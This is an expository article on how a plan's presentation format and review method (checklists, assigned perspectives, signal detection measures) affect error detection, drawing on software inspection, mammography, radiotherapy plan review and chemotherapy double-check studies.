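# How the Presentation of a Plan Affects Whether Reviewers Find Its Errors

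## What plan reviewers do and how error detection is measured

A plan is an ordered list of steps proposed for reaching a goal. Reviewing a plan means reading it, before or after someone carries it out, and deciding whether to accept it. Hospital staff, engineers and pilots have long reviewed plans that other people wrote. Software now also writes many plans for people to approve, which adds the risk of overreliance (accepting an automated output that is wrong).

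A plan's presentation format is the form in which reviewers see it. The same steps can appear as a paragraph, a numbered list, a table, a flowchart or a timeline. Whether the format affects how many errors reviewers find depends a good deal on what counts as an error and what counts as finding one.

### Four ways a plan can go wrong

Suppose a program proposes this plan for updating the website of a small online shop:

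1. Tell customers that the shop will close for an hour.
2. Take the shop offline.
3. Copy the customer database.
4. Install the new version of the shop software.
5. Place a test order.
6. Put the shop back online.

The reviewer is the owner, who has to approve the plan. The plan would have a wrong step if step 3 copied the test site's database, which has no real customer records. It would have a missing step if it had no step 3, and a misordered step if the copy came after the installation, because the new software might already have altered the data. A superfluous step is one the goal does not need, such as resetting every customer's password, and it can also do harm.

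A missing step is harder to find than a wrong one because there is no text to check. An owner who reads "copy the test database" can compare those words with what she knows. If the step is absent, the remaining five are all correct, and she will find the error only if she works out for herself what an update requires and compares that with the list.

Experiments on fault trees suggest that people often miss what a plan leaves out. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to evaluate trees for the event "a car fails to start". They varied what the trees contained and found that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". People also gave a cause more weight when the tree split it into two branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) found that when experimenters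 remove branches, people do not move the full probability of those branches to the one for "all other" causes. The main reason seems to be availability, meaning that people judge by the causes that come easily to mind. Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, use the term omission neglect for the same difficulty with advertisements and social media that leave out drawbacks. The fault-tree evidence is indirect because the participants were judging probabilities, not looking for faults in a plan.

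Readers can also miss errors that are on the page. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, review experiments from their own laboratory in which adults read sentences, some with a planted error, and then said whether anything was wrong. Readers noticed a repeated noun about 90% of the time, a transposition of two words about 86%, a missing "the" 67%, and a doubled "the" only 46%. Even when their eyes landed on both copies of the doubled word, they missed the repetition a third of the time, and their eye movements on those trials looked the same as those of people reading a correct sentence. Huang and Staub favour the explanation that readers infer what the writer probably meant and treat the slip as noise.

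These are words, not plan steps, and a superfluous word was harder to notice than a missing one. That ranking probably does not carry over to plans, but the mechanism might. An owner who has updated her shop many times knows to make a copy before the installation, so she could read a five-step plan that omits the copy as though it had six steps.

### Seeded errors and what experimenters count

Counting the errors that reviewers miss requires knowing where the errors are, and in ordinary work nobody knows, at least until something breaks. Experimenters therefore use seeded errors, which are faults they deliberately put into plans they have good reason to think sound. They leave some of the plans unaltered and give reviewers the mixture, because if every plan were flawed, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. To compare two formats, they assign reviewers to formats at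 random or have each reviewer use both formats on different plans.

The detection rate is the share of real errors, or of flawed plans, that reviewers identify. The two rates can differ. An owner might reject the plan with no database copy because she dislikes the wording of the customer notice, and her rejection would count as a detection in a study that only counts rejected plans. Studies that ask reviewers to point to the fault avoid this problem. A false alarm is a sound plan or step that a reviewer wrongly marks as faulty, and the approval rate is the share of all plans, flawed and sound, that reviewers accept.

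Many studies also record how long reviewers take and how confident they are. If a format raises detection but doubles reading time, the gain may come entirely from slower reading. Confidence matters most when the reviewer is wrong, because a reviewer who is certain that a flawed plan is sound will not ask a colleague about it, as one with doubts might.

### Telling ability apart from readiness to reject

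A reviewer can raise her detection rate simply by rejecting more plans, without getting better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. Signal detection theory separates that ability from her tendency to reject plans. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account and the formulas.

Applied to plan review, the model runs as follows. Each plan leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Flawed plans raise more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, because some sound plans look odd and some flawed ones look fine. The reviewer rejects a plan when her suspicion passes a threshold. Let H be the detection rate (the share of flawed plans she rejects) and F the false-alarm rate (the share of sound plans she rejects). The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns a proportion into a distance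 in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a reviewer distinguishes flawed plans from sound ones. A value of 0 means that she cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, measures where she sets her threshold for rejecting a plan. A value of 0 means that she leans neither way, a positive value means that she is reluctant to reject, and a negative value means that she is quick to reject.

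Take 100 plans, of which 20 are flawed and 80 sound. Reviewers see them in format A or in format B.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans rejected (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Sound plans rejected (of 80) | 8 | 24 |
| Detection rate H | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate F | 10% | 30% |
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.16 |

Format B has a higher detection rate than format A, 80% against 60%, only because it makes reviewers more willing to reject plans. Its d′ is slightly lower, and the large difference between the formats is in c. Under the model, if reviewers using format A had rejected 24 sound plans, as reviewers using B did, they would have caught about 17 of the 20 flawed ones, one more than reviewers using B caught.

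The approval rate is just as easy to misread. A perfect reviewer would approve 80 of these plans. Reviewers using format A also approved 80, but 8 of those were flawed.

With format B, reviewers approved 4 flawed plans, compared with 8 with format A, but they also rejected 16 more sound plans, or 4 for each extra flawed plan they caught. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if a flawed plan can wipe out a customer database. But the shop could probably have achieved the same tradeoff with format A by telling reviewers to be stricter.

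The distinction also matters in factories, where quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' readiness to report a fault, and that the remedies for this would fail if their ability to detect faults had declined instead. They also point out that several other common scores, including the percentage of correct answers and the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, mix ability and readiness in the same way.

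The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for flawed and sound plans. Experimenters cannot test this from accept-or-reject answers, but they can from graded ratings, such as how sure the reviewer is on a scale from 1 to 6, which is another reason to collect confidence ratings. Separately, a detection rate of 100% or a false-alarm rate of 0% gives an infinite z. One common way to avoid this is to add 0.5 to the counts of detections and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of flawed and sound plans, before calculating the rates.

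The small sample is perhaps the more serious problem. With only 20 flawed plans, the standard error of each d′ in the example is about 0.35 (treating the 100 decisions as independent). The gap between 1.53 and 1.37 could easily be chance, so the example gives no good evidence that the formats differ in sensitivity.

### Same information, different effort

Even in a large experiment, a higher d′ for one format can be attributed to the format only if both versions of the plan had the same content. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two ways in which displays can be equivalent. Two displays are informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. The distinction grew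 out of a 1970s debate in psychology over whether the mind holds image-like representations, as *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) explains. It rests on an analogy with computers, in which programmers can encode the same data in several ways that suit different kinds of processing.

Larkin and Simon divided the work of using a display into search, recognition and inference. A reader of sentences has to search a list for the facts that belong together, which may be far apart. A diagram groups facts by location, so a reader who has found one often finds the next beside it. Diagrams can also make recognition easier. People readily see a smooth curve or a maximum in a graph, but not in a table of the same coordinates. Inference differs less between the two displays, provided the reader applies equivalent rules to both.

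One of Larkin and Simon's examples is a physics problem with three pulleys, two weights and some ropes. To keep the information constant, they converted a statement in ordinary English into a list of formal sentences, and then converted those into a diagram. The diagram helped mainly by reducing search, though they remark that diagrams are largely useless to students who have not learned to draw physical inferences from them. Their argument rests on models of problem solving and not on counts of errors found, so it gives a reason to expect that format could matter to reviewers but does not show that it does.

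Experiments on plans can easily break informational equivalence by accident. A study might compare the six-step list with a table that has an extra column saying how to undo each step. Beside the installation, that column reads "restore the database copy". If the plan has no step that makes a copy, the table exposes the omission, and reviewers who see the table will probably find more missing steps than those who see the list. The undo notes may account for the whole difference, since they could have exposed the omission just as well in a list. To find out, the experimenters would need to test the list and the table, each with and without the notes.

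Flowcharts raise a subtler version of the problem. The list above doesn't specify what happens if the test order fails, but a flowchart that treats the test as a decision needs a branch for failure. Whoever converts the list must invent that branch, so the flowchart contains a different plan, and perhaps a better one.

### Rare errors

Experimenters also decide how many of the plans to put errors in, and this affects how reviewers behave. The evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an image of a bag. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

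The effect also seems to hold for experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, so gradually that cancers stayed at around 1% of cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

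Applying the formulas above to these rates gives a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, the expected shift towards caution when cancers are rare. d′ is also lower in the clinic, at 1.37 against 1.79. This difference may be noise, since the rates pool several readers and only 50 cancers, or it may reflect other differences between a clinic and a laboratory, which Evans and colleagues acknowledge they could not remove.

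The wider literature suggests that rarity mainly shifts the criterion. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity produced a large shift in the criterion (standardised difference −1.80, 95% interval −2.14 to −1.46) and no reliable change in sensitivity (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The criterion shift may be somewhat overestimated, since smaller studies tended to report more extreme shifts. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. People who approve software-written plans seldom get such prompt feedback, so their shift may be smaller than the laboratory average.

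Reading a plan takes more reasoning than scanning an image, so the size of the effect could well differ. Still, a study that seeds errors into half its plans probably overstates the share of errors the same reviewers would catch if one plan in a hundred were flawed. Its estimate of d′ is more likely to carry over. The comparison between two formats should also hold, as long as rarity makes reviewers equally cautious about flagging errors in both. A study that uses only one error rate cannot test that condition.

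## Checklists and assigned perspectives in software inspection

Since the 1990s, software engineers have used seeded errors to compare ways of reviewing documents, mostly requirements (statements of what a program must do), designs and code. These are not quite plans, but they go wrong in similar ways. A requirement can be missing, wrong, unnecessary or in conflict with another.

These experiments keep the document the same and change the readers' instructions. A good checklist question can still add information, as the undo notes did in the website example.

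### The steps of an inspection

Michael Fagan of IBM introduced inspection to software development in the 1970s. Laitenberger, Atkinson and El Emam (2000), in *Using Inspection Technology in Object-Oriented Development Projects*, divide it into four steps:

1. An organiser, often the project manager, chooses the document and schedules the work.
2. Each inspector reads the document alone and lists suspected errors.
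3. The inspectors meet, agree on which suspected errors are real and discard the false alarms.
4. The author corrects the document.

Supporters of inspection claim that it can catch between 50% and 90% of the errors in a document. Inspection meetings seem to contribute less than one might expect. *Are the Perspectives Really Different* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) summarises nine earlier experiments. In three of them, meetings produced no net gain because teams found some new errors in discussion but lost about as many that members had found alone.

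Experimenters have therefore concentrated on the second step. Many also report scores for simulated teams. After the experiment, they pool the errors found by, say, three separate readers and score them as one team's work, although the readers never met.

### What the reader does

In unguided reading, which the literature calls ad hoc reading, the inspector gets the document and relies on her own experience.

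In checklist-based reading, an inspector gets a list of questions, mostly yes-or-no and often based on errors the organisation has made before. *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) lists four weaknesses of checklists. Readers may overlook types of error that nobody has recorded. The lists are often too long and seldom explain how to answer a question. Readers do not have to write down their analysis, so nobody else can repeat it. Every inspector has to check everything, which can overwhelm her with detail.

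In perspective-based reading, the inspector takes the role of someone who will later depend on the document and starts doing that person's work. Basili, Green and colleagues (1996) used three roles in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*. The tester writes tests for the program, the designer drafts a high-level design, and the user writes a user's manual. Each also answers a few questions about the problems they run into as they work.

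Perspective-based reading is a form of scenario-based reading, in which each reader follows a written procedure (the scenario) with a particular responsibility. Defect-based reading, another form, assigns each reader a type of error to look for instead of a role.

Suppose the requirements for a cash machine include this invented sentence: "The machine refuses a withdrawal if the customer has already withdrawn the daily limit." Two inspectors might treat it as follows. The checklist question is also invented, and the tester's instructions are shortened from those Basili and colleagues wrote.

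| | Checklist-based reading | Perspective-based reading, as tester |
|---|---|---|
| What she receives | The question "Does the requirement define every value it uses?" | Instructions to write a test for each requirement, and to consider whether a programmer could interpret it differently |
| What she does | She looks up the daily limit, finds that another page sets it at $500, and answers yes | She writes a test: the customer has withdrawn $400 today and asks for $200. She then has to write down the correct result |
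| What she notices | Probably nothing | The customer has not yet reached the limit, so the machine should pay, and she ends the day with $600. The bank presumably wants a refusal |

The example favors the tester's approach. A checklist with the question "What happens when an amount crosses a limit?" would have exposed the same error, and a tester who tried a withdrawal of $50 would have missed it. The tester's instructions do require her to commit to an answer in writing.

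The same approach could help the shop owner notice the missing database copy, if she had to write the undo notes herself.

### Scenarios against unguided reading

In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared unguided, checklist-based and defect-based reading. They ran the experiment twice, with 24 students each time. The students read requirements for a water-level monitor (24 pages) and a car's cruise control (31 pages), both in a formal notation. Each defect-based reader looked for one group of errors: inconsistent data types, violations of safety properties, or ambiguous and missing information.

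Basili and colleagues report that defect-based readers had a detection rate about 35% higher than the others. Checklist readers did no better than unguided ones. Regnell and colleagues report that the defect-based readers' whole advantage came from the errors their scenarios targeted. The three methods did about equally well on other errors, so the narrower focus does not seem to have made readers worse at finding them.

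In later replications, this result held up with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies but not with 30 students in Bari or 24 in Linköping. Among 50 students at Strathclyde, scenarios had an advantage on the cruise control but not on the water-level monitor.

The NASA experiment by Basili and colleagues compared perspective-based reading with the reviewers' usual technique, which had developed from a set of issues that NASA staff had learned to look for. The participants were professional developers, 12 in a 1994 pilot and 14 in a second run in 1995. Each read two general documents, the requirements for a cash machine (17 pages, 29 seeded errors) and a parking garage (16 pages, 27 seeded errors), and two NASA documents about flight dynamics with 15 seeded errors each. On Monday they reviewed one document of each kind in their usual way. On Wednesday they learned one of the three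 perspectives and used it to review the other two documents.

The researchers then simulated every possible team of three, with one reader from each perspective in the perspective teams. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, they reshuffled the readers between the two halves of the experiment in every possible way and counted how many shuffles produced as large an advantage as the real grouping.

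| Simulated teams of three | Usual technique | Perspectives | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, general documents | 44% | 53% | 0.07 |
| Pilot, NASA documents | 30% | 31% | 0.43 |
| 1995, general documents | 48% | 62% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA documents | 79% | 85% | 0.04 |

Individual readers found far fewer errors. On the general documents in 1995, the average reader found 25% of the errors with the usual technique and 32% when assigned a perspective. On the NASA documents, assigning perspectives did not significantly improve individual results in either run.

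Everyone used the usual technique first. The researchers chose this order because people who have learned a perspective may not be able to stop using it, and because there were too few volunteers for a separate control group. But the Wednesday readers also had two more days of practice and another round of training. Basili and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot separate a learning effect from the effect of the technique.

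The largest difference in the table is between the two runs of the experiment, not between reading techniques. Teams using the usual technique found 30% of the errors in the NASA documents in the pilot and 79% in 1995. Between the runs, the researchers shortened those documents because participants found 27 pages too much for one session. They also added a practice session with a NASA document and moved the readers from their own desks, with telephones and interruptions, to a classroom. The participants were different people too, so one cannot say which change mattered most. The gain of almost 50 percentage points is several times larger than any gain from the perspectives. For someone reviewing a long plan at a busy desk, the conditions of review may well matter more than the technique.

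### Perspectives against checklists

Unguided reading is a weak baseline for judging assigned perspectives. A comparison with checklists is more useful, because most organisations that care enough to train reviewers in perspectives could give them a checklist instead.

Laitenberger and colleagues made this comparison twice with professionals. In the 1999 experiment, 18 practitioners inspected designs in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing software. Teams using perspectives found 58% of the errors on average, and teams using a checklist found 43%. Inspection took 56 minutes of work per error with perspectives and 132 with the checklist.

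*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) reports a study of 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom who inspected code in pairs. Again, the teams with perspectives found more distinct errors than the teams with checklists, and with less effort per error. The researchers expected perspective readers to spend at least as long reading, because they had to write something down, such as test cases or a chart of which parts of the program call which. They also expected these readers to understand the code better and so need less time in the meeting. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning it lacked the full random assignment of a true experiment, but the researchers repeated it twice within the company and combined the three sets of results.

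*An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading* (Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2002) reported a different result, with almost equal individual detection rates for the two methods. The researchers gave 59 third-year students in Osaka UML designs for a seminar administration system or a hospital system, with 15 seeded errors. Students using perspectives found 69% of the errors, and those using a checklist found 70%. The perspective readers finished sooner but took more minutes per error. When the researchers formed simulated teams of three, the checklist teams found more errors.

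*Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) reports two replications in Brazil with mixed results. Undergraduates at two universities inspected the cash machine and parking garage documents, using a checklist on the first day and a perspective on the second. Perspective readers did better on one document in both replications, but checklist readers had the higher detection rate on the other document in the first replication. This weakens the case for perspectives, since the order of the two days should have favoured them.

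*PBR vs. checklist* (2006) reports an experiment in which several teams inspected the same document separately. Perspectives were significantly more effective than the checklist.

### Why the results conflict

Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading*, combined the available experiments on teams in a meta-analysis and found no clear overall benefit from perspectives. On requirements documents, teams with perspectives did better than unguided teams but worse than teams with checklists. He also found "strong indicators of researcher bias". His analysis leaves open whether perspectives help with designs and code, where the professionals in Laitenberger's studies did much better with them.

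One is how the experimenters formed their teams. In Osaka, each checklist reader inspected all the diagrams, while each perspective reader inspected only those relevant to her role. According to the researchers' description of the roles, only the reader in the user's role inspected the activity diagrams, and only the reader in the implementer's role inspected the component diagram. The activity and component diagrams contained 7 of the 15 errors. If every reader finds 70% of the errors in what she reads, a perspective team, with one reader for each of these diagrams, would find 70% of the seven errors, while a checklist team, with three readers working independently, would find 97%. By this arithmetic, the checklist teams would have found more errors even if the two techniques were equally good.

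Readers who spend less time in total and more minutes on each error must find fewer errors on average, so the individual score of 69% from Osaka is presumably a share of the errors in the diagrams that each role covered, not of all 15.

In the NASA experiment, people with more experience did not have higher detection rates. Regnell and colleagues summarise a 1998 experiment at Maryland with 66 students, in which perspectives helped those with little or medium experience but did not significantly help those with a lot. Fabbri and colleagues cite one proposed explanation, that experienced inspectors who know the field ignore the procedure and fall back on their own habits. This fits the results for individuals in the NASA experiment, who improved on cash machines and parking garages but not on flight dynamics.

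Students in Bari and Linköping had a different difficulty. According to the experimenters, they knew little about the subject and had to learn too many new things at once. A 1999 meta-analysis of the defect-based experiments suggested that readers did better when they already knew the notation, and that American students may have understood the cruise control better because such devices were more common in American cars. The available data were not enough to test either idea.

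The type of document also changes the task. Someone inspecting a design can compare it with the requirements, and the Osaka students knew the requirements were free of errors. They had also spent the previous week working on the same system. Someone inspecting requirements has no earlier document to compare them with and must rely more on their own idea of what the program should do. This may partly explain why single readers found about 70% of the errors in Osaka and 25% to 32% of those in NASA's general documents. Most plans that software proposes probably resemble requirements in this respect, because the only earlier document is a short statement of the goal.

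Differences in checklist quality may explain why one experiment finds checklists no better than unguided reading and another finds them equal to perspectives. The Osaka team wrote its checklist with the known weaknesses of checklists in mind. Its 20 questions fit on one page and stated where to look for an error as well as how to recognise it, so it was already partway to being a scenario. An experimenter who wants to show that a new technique is better than checklists has little incentive to write an excellent one.

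In the list by Regnell and colleagues, five of the nine experiments clearly favoured scenarios of some kind. All five teams included at least one author of the 1995 paper by Porter and colleagues or of the NASA paper, as did the teams behind the UML and Bosch experiments. The groups in Strathclyde, Linköping, Lund and Osaka, who found mixed results or no benefit, were mostly new to the technique. One exception is the experiment in Bari, which found no benefit even though one of the NASA authors worked on it. The pattern doesn't imply dishonesty, since people who have invented a technique are likely to teach it well and to know which documents suit it.

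Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare. The cash machine document had 29 known errors in the NASA experiment and 37 in the Brazilian one, and the parking garage document had 27 and 32. A reader who finds ten errors in the cash machine document has a detection rate of 34% by the first count and 27% by the second, so it is safer to compare techniques within a study. The experiments are also old, and developers now often review small changes on a screen rather than twenty-page documents in a classroom, so I don't expect the percentages to carry over to current reviews.

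### Whether different readers find different errors

Assigned perspectives could help in two ways. Each reader might find more errors because she has to produce something, or a team might find more because its members notice different errors. The second is the usual argument for assigning three roles instead of one.

Regnell and colleagues tested assigned perspectives with 30 students in Lund, ten for each, using the cash machine and parking garage documents. Readers in the user's role described typical uses of the system, testers sorted possible inputs into classes, and designers drew up a structured model. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many errors they found, how many they found per hour, or which ones they found. The researchers' simulation indicated that 30 participants were enough to detect fairly small differences. An earlier experiment in Kaiserslautern, run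 twice with about 25 students each time, also found no significant differences between the perspectives in detecting five types of error.

By contrast, *PBR vs. checklist* reports that the errors readers found overlapped less in perspective teams than in checklist teams.

The NASA figures allow a rough estimate of how much the readers' findings overlapped. Three readers who each independently find 24.6% of the errors should together find about 57%. The 1995 teams using the usual technique found 48% of the errors in the general documents, because readers tended to notice the same, easier ones. Three independent readers at the perspective rate of 32.1% should find about 69%, and the actual teams found 62%. Perspective readers therefore overlapped a little less, but higher individual scores alone would predict about 12 of the 14 points their teams gained. In the pilot run, the overlap was about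 the same for both techniques.

This suggests that most of the benefit came from each person reading better, and only a little from dividing the work. If so, someone reviewing a plan alone could benefit from writing a test for each step, even without two colleagues in other roles. But two days' practice would also raise individual scores, so the calculation doesn't rule out practice as an explanation for the NASA result.

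More detailed instructions do not seem to improve detection much. In an experiment in Trondheim with 48 students, readers who received a more prescriptive version of the perspectives spent longer on the documents, but their detection rate was not significantly higher.

### False alarms and serious errors

The main results of these experiments are detection rates, not d′. The Trondheim readers with the more detailed instructions reported significantly fewer suspected errors, but their detection rate was not significantly different. They may have raised fewer false alarms, an improvement that the detection rate would not show. In Osaka, students also reported errors that the researchers had not seeded. These turned out to be false alarms, and the researchers left them out of the scores.

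False alarms waste the time of the inspector who records them and then of everyone at the meeting. Sabaliauskaite (2004), in *Investigating Defect Detection in Object-Oriented Design and Cost-Effectiveness of Software Inspection*, proposes measures of inspection that count this wasted effort. In *PBR vs. checklist*, meetings were more valuable to checklist teams, partly because of the number of false alarms the teams removed there. Checklist readers may have brought more false alarms to the meetings. Someone who approves a plan alone has no such meeting, so a technique that relies on one to remove false alarms would suit them less well.

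A plain detection rate also gives every error equal weight, so a clumsy customer notice in the website plan would count as much as a missing database copy. Usage-based reading is meant to correct this. Reviewers work from use cases, which describe what people will do with the system, and concentrate on the parts that matter most to those people. In *An experimental comparison of usage-based and checklist-based reading* (2003), reviewers who read this way found the errors most critical to users more effectively and efficiently than reviewers with a checklist. The shop owner's equivalent would be to start with the steps that could lose customer data and leave the wording of the notice until last.

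## Checklists for checking radiotherapy plans and drug orders

Radiotherapy departments routinely check computer-generated plans before treatment. Medical physicists do much of this work, usually with long checklists, and several teams have measured how many errors they catch. Nurses who double-check chemotherapy have a similar task, and an experiment with them shows more directly how a checklist's wording affects what people find.

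### What the physicist checks

Xia, Sintay and colleagues wrote a guideline for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (2021), which describes the usual sequence:

1. A radiation oncologist prescribes the site, the total dose and the number of sessions.
2. Staff take a CT scan of the patient in the treatment position and mark a reference point on the skin.
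3. The oncologist outlines the tumour on the scan. The oncologist or the planner adds a margin around it, to allow for movement and small errors in positioning, and outlines the nearby organs.
4. The planner uses software to find a set of beams that gives the target the prescribed dose and spares the organs.
5. A physicist reviews the plan before the first session.
6. The therapists who operate the machine do their own check.

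The finished plan consists mostly of machine settings: the angle, shape and output of each beam, and the isocentre, the point in the body where the beams converge. The physicist sees these in tables. The dose appears as lines drawn over slices of the scan, and as graphs of how much of each organ receives a given dose. Some plans also include simulated X-rays that show the anatomy from a beam's direction.

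In *Strategies for Effective Physics Plan and Chart Review in Radiation Therapy*, Ford, Conroy and colleagues (2020) present the recommendations of AAPM's Task Group 275 on what to look for. The group surveyed AAPM members about current practice and ranked possible failures by risk. For the first review of photon and electron treatments, the most common kinds, the paper lists 112 high-risk failures, with tables of recommended checks. In *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, Semeniuk and Wroe (2026) count 135 items for the physicist to check in that paper and 44 in the guideline by Xia and colleagues, which is meant as a minimum standard.

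### How many errors the check catches

Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012), in *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, examined 4,407 incident reports from two clinics, none of which involved harm to a patient. For the 292 most serious, they asked which of 15 common checks could have detected the problem. The physicist's plan review could have detected 63%, and no other check reached 50%. A combination of seven checks could have detected 97%. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the person doing each check notices every detectable problem, though later papers sometimes cite them as the share of errors that the checks do catch.

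Reviewers miss many of the errors that a check could catch. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, studied 356 potentially serious near misses that arose before the physicist's review at one institution. The review caught or could have caught 180 of them (51%). Of these, 125 went through the review, and the physicists caught 47 of those 125 (38%). The true rate could be lower, because incident records omit errors that nobody noticed, or higher, because they probably also omit many that physicists fixed without filing a report.

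Seeded errors avoid that problem. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) put 17 errors into six mock patient charts and had eight physicists review the charts as they would a normal plan. The physicists detected 67% of the errors (95% interval 58% to 75%), though the rate varied widely by type of error.

| Seeded error | Detection rate | 95% interval |
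|---|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre on the simulated X-ray | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescription | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality-assurance result | 85% | 58–96% |
| Wrong isocentre position in the planning software | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

Two of these errors concern the isocentre, and physicists caught one of them more than twice as often as the other. On a simulated X-ray, a misplaced isocentre is visible against the bones. In the planning software, the physicist probably has to compare its position with the records of the original scan. The difference is consistent with detection depending on how a plan displays an error as well as on what the error is, but the two errors may have differed in other ways. The result for the wrong scan rests on about six reviews, judging by the width of the interval.

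The overall rate may have been higher in the mock charts (67% against 38%) partly because errors were common there, with nearly three per chart. AAPM's *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review* offers practice charts because a physicist in ordinary work may check several plans before meeting a significant problem. The mammogram readers described earlier also missed more when cancers were rare. But the errors in the incident records were also different, and perhaps harder to find.

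Reviewing plans as a group does not clearly solve the problem. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* cites a blinded study in which weekly chart rounds, where staff go through plans together, caught 55% of simulated errors. The paper also describes a clinic where a daily review of the outlines caught errors before anyone used the outlines to make a plan.

### Specific and general checklist items

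Unlike in these studies, researchers in Toronto varied the checklist in an experiment published in 2010. The experiment was on the double check of chemotherapy pumps, in which one nurse programs the pump and a second verifies the settings, the drug label, the doctor's order and the patient's identity.

The researchers observed nurses at work for 30 hours, then revised the unit's checklist. Ten nurses from the unit tried both versions in a simulated ward, where actors playing patients interrupted them. Each nurse checked seven pumps with each list, and half used the old list first. The researchers planted four types of error.

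| Type of error | Old list | New list | Detected, old | Detected, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pump setting | An item for each setting | The same, in the order of the pump's screens | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong patient | An instruction at the top of the form | An item: check the name and record number on the armband against the label | 15% | 80% |
| Label differs from order | "Check the label against the order", in effect, without naming the details | Unchanged | 45% | 60% |
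| Order clinically inappropriate | Nothing | A reminder to stop and ask whether the order makes sense | 0% | 0% |

Only the difference for wrong-patient errors was statistically significant. Both forms told nurses to check the armband, but the researchers had noticed that nurses did not routinely follow the instruction at the top of the old form. The new form made it an item in the sequence and named the two things to compare, and detection rose from 3 of 20 errors to 16 of 20. Because the new item was more precise, the two forms did not carry exactly the same information, but this result comes closer than most of the evidence so far to showing an effect of format alone.

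The reminder to think read "STOP! Knowing all you know, does this order make sense to you?" and came with the "five rights" that nurses learn (right patient, drug, dose, route and time). It had no effect, as nurses missed all 30 clinical errors with each list.

The likely explanation is that finding the errors required different kinds of work. To find a wrong pump setting, a nurse compares a number on a screen with a number on a label, and a specific checklist item identifies which two numbers to compare. To find an inappropriate dose, she has to compare the order with what she knows about chemotherapy and this patient, and the reminder doesn't give her a second number to check it against. Pfeiffer (2020) argues that hospitals should stop calling both activities double checking, because the first requires attention and the second requires critical thinking.

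The items that described the comparison of label and order in general terms had middling results, which fits this account. A checklist might still have helped with the clinical errors. If a common mistake is a dose too high for the patient's weight, an item could give the maximum dose per kilogram, so that reviewers compare two numbers instead of judging the dose themselves. Someone has to anticipate the mistake first. The same holds for the website plan with the missing database copy. The item "the plan copies the customer database before installing anything" gives the owner a specific step to look for, whereas "is the plan complete?" does not.

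The new list put the pump settings first so that nurses would read the pump before they knew what to expect. This did not improve detection, and the researchers concluded that they had only moved the problem, because nurses now saw what they expected when they compared their completed list with the order. The overall detection rates, 38% with the old list and 55% with the new, are averages of the rates for the four error types. If every seeded error counts equally, the gap narrows to 51% against 58%, because pump settings made up nearly half the errors and nurses did slightly worse on those with the new list.

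### Checklists for automatically generated plans

Software can now outline the organs and design the beams for radiotherapy with almost no human input. The Radiation Planning Assistant, designed for clinics in low- and middle-income countries, does this from a CT scan and a short form. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a checklist tailored to this software would help physicists find its errors.

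Eight physicists reviewed ten plans, five with seeded errors, in their usual way. Two weeks later they reviewed ten more with a 90-item checklist. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the list and 35 of 40 (88%) with it. Without the list, they most often missed a wrongly scaled dose, which two of the eight caught, compared with six when they had the list. As in the NASA experiment on software requirements, everyone used the new method second, so practice may explain part of the gain.

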